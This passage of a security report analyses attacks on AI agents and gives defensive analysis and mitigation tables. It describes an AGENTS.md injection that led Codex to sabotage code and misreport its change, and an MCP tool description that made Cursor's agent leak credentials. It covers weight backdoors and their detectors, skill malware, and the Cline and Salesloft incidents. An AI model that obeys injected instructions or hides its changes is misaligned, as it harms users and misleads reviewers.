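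Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives some reason for optimism about backdoors planted by poisoning training data. The attacker supplies examples of inputs that should and should not set off the backdoor, so if the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule about as accurately. If the backdoor misses 2 per cent of triggers and reacts wrongly to 1 per cent of other inputs, the defender can expect an error rate of 2 per cent at most. An attacker could choose a rule that nobody can learn without a secret key, but then the model could not learn it from the examples either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

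The defender in this argument already has many examples of the trigger, which are the hardest thing to get in practice. Kaneko's result concerns recovering the rule behind a backdoor, so it does not help a company find out whether its model has one. The result also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. A dishonest publisher could do that, but someone who only plants web pages could not.

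A user can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the tiny changes that a backdoor depends on. This works only if the user knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it.

### How well detectors work in practice

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a language model, so the user does not have to guess it. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the scanner lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt. The method assumes that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples, and that the model memorised some of them and can repeat them, so that the trigger appears in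 the generated text.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests that assumption on a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covers one backdoor and only the scanner's starting point, so it gives no general error rate. The trigger was also a tone of writing, which a model is probably less likely to repeat word for word than a fixed phrase. Natural triggers like those in Back-Reveal could cause the same difficulty.

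A scanner may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the backdoors it examined. But the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke this activity down into many separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a company checking a new download cannot do. Their method seems more useful after an incident, when investigators have an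 input that caused the harm. Even then, switching off a feature that recognises the trigger may not stop the behaviour, because other features sometimes control it.

Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, a detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original, finds the main directions in which the weights changed, and raises an alarm when a task activates those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also raised an alarm on 97 per cent of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless website tasks. The researchers explain that the data used to set the normal range differed from the tasks the agent later received. A company would often have the same problem, since it cannot predict everything its customers will ask.

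Backdoors can also be detected from an agent's behaviour, without examining the model's weights. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, half of them normal and half showing an attack. The detectors used 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the amount of data sent out. A detector trained on traces from one model was 92.7 per cent accurate on new traces from that model, but only 49.2 per cent accurate on traces from the other five, about the same as chance. The normal timing of steps varied greatly between models, perhaps partly because they ran on different providers' hardware.

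Training one detector on all six models, and telling it which model had produced each trace, raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent. Sanna reports that this detector missed 7.0 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1 per cent of normal traces. Those error rates imply an accuracy of about 93 per cent, not 90.6, but the figures are close enough to show the practical difficulty. In Sanna's example, a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and 100 of them involve an attack. The detector would miss about seven attacks and raise about 700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

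This study is weaker evidence about hidden behaviour in weights than its title suggests. Sanna simulated attacks by adding malicious examples to the agent's instructions or tampering with its tools, rather than using models with backdoors in their weights. Sanna also trained the detector on examples of the same attacks used to test it. The study assumes that attackers do not try to evade the detector, though Sanna acknowledges that they could, for instance by making the agent keep to its normal timing.

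### Weight backdoors in real attacks

Researchers planted all of the weight backdoors described above. Matsuoka's review of sources up to August 2026 cites only controlled experiments for backdoors in weights, but it cites real malicious files on Hugging Face for ordinary code hidden in models. Matsuoka found no public case in which a dormant rule, a later trigger and an agent's access combined to cause widespread damage, though someone may still have released a backdoored model. JFrog's 495 malicious models are much firmer evidence of what attackers do, and the attacks JFrog describes there are typical of ordinary malicious code.

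Research papers give a different impression because they concentrate on what is possible. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 attacks on agents, of which 19 were backdoors with a trigger, but they warn that such counts reflect what people have written about, not how often attacks happen.

One possible reason for the lack of known weight backdoor attacks is that attackers have good reasons to prefer malicious code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. With a weight backdoor, the attacker has to wait until a victim connects the model to something valuable, and then get the trigger into the model's input. Another possible reason is that nobody would have noticed such attacks. The scanners on model hubs look for dangerous code, so their counts would leave out weight backdoors even if there were many. The available evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. The first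 seems sufficient for thieves who want passwords quickly, but less so for an attacker as patient as Jia Tan, who was behind the XZ Utils backdoor.

Malicious code in a model file is therefore the more likely danger for the kitchenware company, and the one it can do more about before using the model. The company has no test that could show that the weights are free of backdoors. Matsuoka points out that a model running on a machine without network access cannot send anything to an attacker by itself, whatever its weights contain. That protection does not apply to the company's agent, which has a mailbox.

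## What can an attacker do with the access an agent has been given?

The kitchenware company can list everything its agent can reach, whatever the model's weights contain. An attacker would have to use the same mailbox, order database and payment service whether the attack came through a trigger planted in the weights or a hostile email. The company can therefore estimate the worst outcome without knowing which kind of attack it will face.

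### How an agent gets its access

Some agents inherit the access of the person who starts them. A coding assistant that a developer starts in a terminal can usually read every file the developer can read and use the services the developer is logged in to. The developer grants this access by running the program, without a separate approval step.

Other agents hold a long-lived key. The company's payment service, for example, issues a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Anyone with a copy can use the key, often for years, and the payment service's records show that it was used but not who used it.

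The agent's connection to the mailbox uses delegated access, in which a user lets an application act on an account without giving it the password. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which includes the consent screen the developer approved. After the approval, the provider issues an access token, which typically works for about an hour, and often a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens without asking again. This is safer than sharing a password because the user can limit the application to certain actions and cancel that access without changing the password. But the application may still be renewing its access months after the developer has forgotten about it, and a thief who copies an access token can usually use it just as the application would.

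Who stores the tokens also matters. The kitchenware company runs its own agent, so a thief would have to break into the company to get them. A business that rents an agent from a vendor leaves its tokens with the vendor, alongside other customers' tokens.

A service that receives an agent's request checks only whether the credential is valid and covers the action. It has no way to check whose words led the agent to make the request.

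### The confused deputy

Programs misused their owners' access in this way long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about which language features people used. It stored these in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

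The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program in this position that uses one party's authority to carry out another party's request.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list of forbidden names. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

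He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give their holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

The company's agent can become a confused deputy without any hidden instructions. Suppose a customer asks about an order using somebody else's order number. The customer has no right to see that order, but the agent can read all orders, so the database returns it. This is Hardy's case with an order number in place of a file name. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, lists acting beyond the caller's authority among the weaknesses that testers can find only by interacting with a running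 agent. Reading the agent's source code does not generally reveal them.

Prompt injection gives an outsider much more control than Tymshare's customer had. That customer could choose only a file's name, and the compiler's code determined the contents. Someone who writes to the company's agent may influence which tools it calls, in what order and with what data. A harmless customer might also forward a message that contains an attacker's instructions.

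Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". An injected instruction gets the trust that should go only to the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the program acts. This supports Hardy's diagnosis, although the finding depends on the judgement of the one person who classified all 116 papers in the survey.

Capabilities would solve only part of the problem for agents. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in different parts of its code, so a programmer could specify which authority applied to each. A language model's decisions aren't separated in this way, so a programmer can't assign an authority to each one. The program around the model can still limit the agent's authority for each task, for example by giving it a reference only to the orders of the customer whose email it is answering.

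### Why permissions have to be judged together

The agent needs to read mail to receive complaints, read orders to check them, and send mail to reply. A developer who considers these permissions one at a time has good reason to approve each. Together they allow an outsider to extract customer data in four steps:

1. The attacker sends a complaint to the customer-service address and includes an instruction meant for the agent.
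2. The agent reads the message and follows the instruction.
3. It looks up other customers' names, addresses and purchases in the order database.
4. It sends them to the attacker in its reply.

The attacker doesn't steal a password, and the agent stays within its permissions. Removing one permission can block the attack, but some permissions are harder to give up than others, and removing one that seems like a sensible choice doesn't block it.

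| What the company removes | Does it break the path? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reading incoming mail | Yes, because the attacker's text no longer reaches the agent | The agent has nothing to do |
| Reading any orders | Yes, because the agent has no order data to send | The agent cannot check complaints |
| Reading orders of anyone but the customer it is answering | Yes, for other customers' orders | Small, if the program can identify the customer |
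| Sending mail | Yes, if a person reads each draft before sending it | A person's time for every reply |
| Sending mail to anyone but the person who wrote | No, because the attacker wrote the message | Small |

The most useful single restriction is therefore to remove the agent's access to other customers' orders. The program around the model has to enforce this limit, because a hostile message could make the model ignore it. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the program also has to send the reply to the address in the customer's record.

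This change protects the order database, but an attacker can still misuse the agent's access to email and payments. The mailbox contains years of old emails with customers' details, so the agent should see only the current conversation. The mailbox may also receive password reset links for the company's other accounts. An attacker could request such a link and have the agent forward it, which needs only permission to read and send mail. The attacker could also steal money through refunds if the agent can read mail and make payments.

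Adding a permission later can reopen a path the company had closed. If the company stops the agent from sending mail and then gives it a web browser, a hostile message could make it put customer data in a web request instead. Hardy made a similar point about the compiler, whose code was correct when it was written but became unsafe when Tymshare added a permission. A consent screen does not help much, because it covers one service at a time and the risk comes from combinations. An agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and different people may have approved the permissions months apart.

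### Clinejection

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent whose makers had recently announced five million installations. The security researcher Adnan Khan had already described in *Clinejection* (2026) how an outsider could get the credentials to publish one by posting a single message on GitHub. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), agrees with Khan's on how the weakness worked.

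On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude in an automated workflow. The maintainers let any GitHub user start it by opening an issue, which made sense for a service meant to give everyone a first response. The workflow placed the issue's title directly in the model's instructions, so a stranger could write part of them.

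The maintainers also allowed the agent to run commands, although it only needed to read files and make a few calls to GitHub to sort issues. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to tell the agent to install a package the attacker had prepared. The package's code would run during installation, before the model could examine it. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the instruction every time. Rizwan concludes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

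Cline's maintainers had limited the issue agent's workflow to reading the repository and writing to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. However, GitHub lets a project's workflows share a cache of stored files, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded its dependencies from that cache. An attacker could use the issue agent to plant code there, and the release workflow would run it that night with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

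Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions were as powerful as those for normal releases, though the maintainers may have expected them to be less dangerous. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied each token to the publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both versions. The npm token covered one package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line program under the same package name. An attacker with a stolen nightly token could therefore publish an ordinary release to all of Cline's users.

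Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked them all.

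At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The release was available for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts its downloads at about 4,000. The old token apparently let the attacker bypass a safer publishing process that Cline had already set up (Plate, 2026). Cline's editor extensions, which account for most of its reach, were not affected because the team had replaced their tokens. A one-day delay on installing new packages would also have avoided this release.

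The only change in the release was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands on its user's machine. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access. But Plate, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considers the impact low because the release neither installed nor started that service. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the advisory for the release, also rates its severity as low. The harm was small because the attacker chose a mild payload, and they could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer.

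The thief probably got in through the issue agent. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. They matched traces left by his publicly available tool for attacking caches. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that another person found his public test and used it against Cline. But Khan calls the issue agent only the most obvious path, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. The experiment on the copied repository is strong evidence that the weakness existed, but weaker evidence that the thief used it.

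### The Salesloft Drift theft

An attacker who has an agent's tokens does not need to deceive its model. Businesses used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to talk to website visitors and turn those conversations into sales leads in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. To do this, Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. In August 2025, thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from those accounts.

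Google's security company Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's public security page. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's later summary mentions the use of Salesloft's GitHub access tokens but leaves open how the attacker got them.

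Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the attacks on Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, including records of users and support cases, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted these credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is an upper estimate of how many had data taken through Drift, and it excludes later break-ins that used passwords found in the data.

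Permission to read support cases can lead to access that no consent screen mentions. If a customer pasted a cloud key into a case, anyone who can read that case may be able to get into the cloud account.

Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) reports Google's warning that the attacker had valid tokens for hundreds of services besides Salesforce, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. On 9 August the attacker used tokens from Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say those tokens gave no access to other accounts in the same organisations.

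The damage to each customer depended on what it had connected. Elastic found one exposed email account, but its Salesforce data was unaffected. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce and considered its risk much lower as a result. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all of its connections in April, four months before the thefts. These are the companies' own assessments, but they fit Google's finding that the attacker could reach only connected accounts.

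Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesloft later invalidated the other OAuth tokens centrally. It could not do this for ordinary keys, so customers who had connected services that way had to cancel each key themselves at the service that had issued it. Central control was therefore an advantage of delegated access.

Unusual network addresses could have revealed the thefts. Salesloft told customers that genuine requests from Drift came from a published set of addresses, and told them to investigate successful connections from any other address. The attacker connected from outside that set, partly through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Some services evidently accepted a valid token without checking where the request came from.

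### Three failures that need different remedies

An agent can have more access than its task needs, keep access after it is no longer needed, or use access on behalf of someone who has no right to it. These failures often occur together, but preventing one does not necessarily prevent the others.

| Case | Excessive access | Access kept too long | Access used on the wrong party's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
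| Tymshare's compiler | Yes. It could write to its whole directory but needed only the statistics file there | No sign of this | Yes. It overwrote billing records at a customer's request |
| Cline | Yes. The issue agent could run commands, and nightly tokens could publish normal releases | Yes. The npm token still worked eight days after Cline tried to revoke it | Probably. Khan showed that it was possible, but nobody has confirmed the thief's method |
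| Salesloft Drift | Probably, where a tool for sales leads could export support cases | Yes. The Salesforce tokens worked for 12 days after the first known theft | No agent was misled. The thief used the tokens directly |

Shorter-lived credentials would have reduced the harm at Cline, where the attacker may have stolen the token two weeks before using it on 17 February. They do little against a hostile email, because the agent may act on it within seconds, while its access is still valid. Better resistance to prompt injection would help against the email but would not have protected Drift's customers.

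Removing access that an agent doesn't need limits the damage in all of these cases, but an attacker can still misuse the access the task requires. The kitchenware company's agent has to be able to pay refunds, so a dishonest customer with a convincing complaint could still get one, up to the amount the agent can pay without approval.

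## How do tools, skills and instruction files come to be trusted by an agent?

The kitchenware company decides which tools its agent may use, but strangers write much of the text that comes with them. In ordinary software, documentation has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. An agent reads the description of every tool and the instructions in every skill it loads, and uses them to decide what to do. Text can now do what used to require code, so a reviewer who checks only a component's code will miss part of what determines the agent's behaviour.

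### What the model sees when a developer adds a tool

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a function for sending email, to the agent's program, which acts as the client. The server can run on the developer's machine, often as a package from npm or PyPI, or on a computer that someone else controls.

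When the client connects, it requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs and a description, and the model reads all of this to learn what the tool does (kayssel, *MCP Security*). The model then picks a tool and writes values for its inputs. The client sends them to the server and passes the result back to the model.

The developer usually approves a tool without seeing the full description that the model reads. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) points out that many clients show only a simplified version. The full description is another route for prompt injection. The company's agent reads it for as long as the tool stays connected, whereas a hostile email reaches the agent only when somebody sends one.

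### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

Invariant Labs built a test MCP server with a tool that added two numbers. The function's code did nothing else, but it accepted a third input, a text field called "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read two files, put their contents in that field, and talk about the mathematics without mentioning the files. One file held the MCP settings of the coding assistant Cursor, which often include credentials for other servers. The other held the developer's private key for logging in to remote machines.

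Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents, including the user's credentials, to the server. It asked the user for confirmation first, but the dialog showed a short tool name and hid most of the input, and even the expanded view left out the key. The user approved what looked like an addition. Someone who had read only the function's code would probably have approved it too.

In a second experiment, the attacker's tool did not have to run. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The attacker's description of the second tool claimed that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address. The agent sent every email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The email tool the user had approved worked correctly, but the model gave it the wrong address.

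Each new server can influence how an agent uses all its other tools. Willison calls this a confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its owner's email account on behalf of whoever wrote an unrelated tool.

These were demonstrations on one assistant in April 2025. Invariant Labs reports no success rates and recommends its own security product among the remedies. Newer models may be harder to mislead this way. But the simplified dialog is a weakness with any model, because the user cannot refuse an action that the client does not show.

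### Tools that change after approval

Some clients ask the developer to approve a server's tools at installation. The server can later send a different description, and the model follows the new one even though the developer hasn't approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull.

The operator of a remote server can change its tools without anything changing on the developer's machine. A malicious change of this kind resembles a malicious release of a trusted package, except that a package release normally gets a new version number. Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a checksum of each tool's description and check it before using the tool. This would not detect a change to the server's code that left the description the same.

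### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025 postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, began stealing its users' email. It was named after Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their programs. Postmark says it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and released 15 versions that worked properly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the next version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. A new line of code in that version added the publisher's address to every email as a hidden recipient.

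Users had approved a tool for sending email through Postmark, and it sent their email but also sent a copy to a stranger. The tool's code did the copying without any hidden instructions to the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would still have used it. The result returned to the model would have shown only that the email was sent. Koi advises victims to check their email logs for the extra recipient.

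It is unclear how much email the publisher obtained. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It concedes that this is guesswork. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643. If that is right, downloads cannot have continued at Koi's weekly rate for much more than a week, and 300 organisations looks high. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the publisher, but copies already installed kept working.

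The remedies that Invariant Labs proposes each stop some of these attacks.

| Attack | Showing the full description | Checking the description's checksum | Pinning the server's package version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions from the start | Helps if someone reads it | No, because the approved text is already malicious | No |
| Description changed after approval | Helps if the client shows the new text | Yes | Yes, if the description is part of the package |
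| Extra code in a new version, as in postmark-mcp | No | No | Yes, for users who pinned an earlier version |
| Code changed on a remote server | No | No | No, because the code is not on the user's machine |

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Skills give a stranger's text even more influence than tool descriptions do. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent reads a skill's short summary when a session starts and loads the full instructions (SKILL.md) when the user's request matches the summary. It then runs any scripts the instructions call for. Unit 42 notes that a skill has the agent's full authority, so a malicious one can act through any account the agent is logged in to. A skill can also steer the agent towards a malicious package, as in Dependency Steering.

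ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the attacker installed on Cline users' machines. In early 2026 Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12 per cent. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had risen to 824, just under 8 per cent. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which judged about 17 per cent of the early skills it analysed to be malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower count of 76, all confirmed by hand, but calls it incomplete because its researchers had no time to review everything their detectors had flagged. Guo and colleagues attribute the 76 to the security company Snyk and put the number of skills scanned at 3,984, which makes the share about 2 per cent.

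These shares come from different weeks and use different definitions of malicious, so they do not establish a trend. They also depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites, and two accounts had published 81 per cent of them. Most of the skills had a prerequisites section with instructions for the agent to download and run a program before using the skill. The program was malware with a name such as openclaw-agent. This is an old form of phishing, but an agent may be able to run the program without asking anyone.

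### The largest academic study

In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues studied registries other than ClawHub. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index skills on GitHub, then narrowed them down in three stages.

1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and had a language model look for manipulative text. This left 4,287 candidates.
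2. They ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials and recorded its network connections and file access for up to 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the original sample.

The registries later removed all 157. One attacker had made 85 of them from a template, each imitating a different brand. Another malicious skill copied a genuine one for making presentations and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. A third told the agent to bcc an outside address on every email without asking or telling the user. This has the same result as the postmark-mcp case, but the attacker only had to write instructions in plain English.

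Of the 632 weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found in these skills, 84 per cent were in the text of SKILL.md and less than 9 per cent were in separate scripts. This is good evidence that scanners have to examine instructions as well as code. The exact proportion is less informative, because one attacker's template accounts for more than half of the weaknesses.

The study probably missed some malicious skills, because 60 seconds is too short to catch one that waits before acting. Liu and colleagues classify 93 per cent of a sample of the unconfirmed candidates as dormant malware. Applied to all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, that would mean about 3,850 more malicious skills, nearly 25 times the number they confirmed. But nobody saw these skills do anything harmful. Most of those that behaved suspiciously in the container but were not confirmed as malicious in the final review turned out to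 be harmless tools, so the larger figure needs much better evidence.

In a separate search of about 150,000 skills across seven registries, *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620. Reviewers confirmed 400 of these as malicious, just under 0.3 per cent of the skills searched, which supports the lower estimate. Malicious skills therefore seem to be rare overall, though heavily concentrated on ClawHub in early 2026.

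### Skills that turned malicious on skills.sh

A malicious skill can do more harm if many people install it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker copied the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The repository included several useful skills, which appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with their text still identical to the original.

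On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker presented this step as part of the only supported way to install Paperclip. The program searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The skills that users had approved were harmless when they first appeared, but some of those users' agents may have run the program.

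The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills led to the guide through another skill. A reviewer who read only one file could therefore find nothing wrong. Honest authors also routinely split instructions across files so that an agent doesn't have to read everything at once.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. The number of victims is unknown. The registry does not count unique users, and the total adds up several skills that people may have installed together. It also includes installs from before 11 July, and installing a skill did not by itself run the stealer. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* refers to 1.7 million downloads in its headline, although the article explains that these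 were not unique users.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Defenders spotted one within two hours and the other within one. The skills stayed malicious for 22 days, until Zenity Labs reported them and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours. A seven-day delay on new installations would have helped against most of the package attacks but not this one, because a user who waited seven days after the skills were listed would have installed them on 12 July, one day after they turned malicious.

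In a press release about its wider research, Zenity (2026) reports finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. TechRadar adds that the researchers found hundreds of empty listings, apparently reserved for later attacks. Zenity announced these findings together with a new service for analysing skills, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. However, archived pages support its account of how popular the Paperclip skills were.

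### Instruction files and the AGENTS.md attack

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the project they are working on. A common one is AGENTS.md, where developers describe how the project is organised and how they want code written. The agent treats the file as coming from the project's owners, although any program that can write to the project's folder can create or change it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The security team wrote a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and depended on a malicious library they had also written. They then asked Codex to change the greeting. While Codex was preparing the project, the library ran, detected Codex's environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program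 and to give those instructions precedence over the user's request.

Codex followed the file, which also instructed it to describe its work as if it had only made the requested change, and to leave a code comment asking other AI systems not to mention the delay in their summaries. The developer had approved a dependency and asked for a new greeting, but received a sabotaged program with a misleading description to review.

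According to NVIDIA, OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. This is largely right about the first step of the attack, because the library was already running code and could have altered the program itself or stolen any secrets within reach. NVIDIA acknowledges that the attack depends on this access.

The reply is less convincing about what happens next. Codex was working in an isolated environment without internet access, which limits what a malicious library can do on its own. But the change Codex proposes leaves that environment, with an explanation that a colleague may trust. If the library had edited the program directly, Codex might have noticed the unexpected change and reported it. But once the file had redirected Codex, it had instructions to hide the change. A developer who read the changed lines would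 still have seen the delay, so the attack works best against people who rely on summaries.

OpenAI's comparison also covers only attackers who can already run code. An outside contributor could propose a new sentence for an open-source project's AGENTS.md, and a maintainer might accept it as a harmless documentation edit. The attacker would then have influence over every agent that later works on the project, without compromising any dependency.

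### Persistence in an assistant's configuration

An attacker who changes an assistant's configuration files can keep control after the victim has removed the original malware. These files list the MCP servers to connect to and may contain hooks, which are commands that the assistant's program runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a session starts or before each tool call. The program runs hooks regardless of the model's judgement. A hook added by malware keeps running even after the developer deletes the package or skill that planted it.

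Liu and colleagues found several skills that misused Claude Code in this way. One installed hooks that monitored everything the agent did, sent the results of its tool calls to an outside server and copied its memory at the end of each session. Two others did nothing until a codeword arrived through a hook. Another redirected all requests for Claude models through the attacker's server, so the attacker could read every prompt and document the user sent. Only six of the 157 malicious skills attacked the assistant's own machinery, but such attacks are hard to notice because the assistant keeps working.

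Malicious packages have the same opportunity, since they run with the developer's rights. Like the Tensorlake worm, the credential stealer in the Paperclip campaign searched for coding assistants' configuration files. A package can also write the file that directs the agent, as NVIDIA's library shows. Matsuoka lists persistence in an agent's stored state among the attack steps already seen in real incidents. Cleaning up after a malicious package therefore also requires checking the assistant's hooks, server list and instruction files, since the next session may otherwise restart the malware.

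### How well scanners and registries catch malicious skills

Registries cannot rely on people to read every skill. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on skills.sh. Users do little reviewing. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78 per cent of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 had no stars or comments.

ClawHub runs three automated scanners. One uses a language model, one looks for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Of the 61,990 skills with a clear result from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of results from the registry, where 82 per cent of flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner.

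To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The skills came from a pool of 276 for which the researchers had the exact files ClawHub had scanned.

| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of its flags that people agreed with | Share of acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
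| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Pattern matching | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

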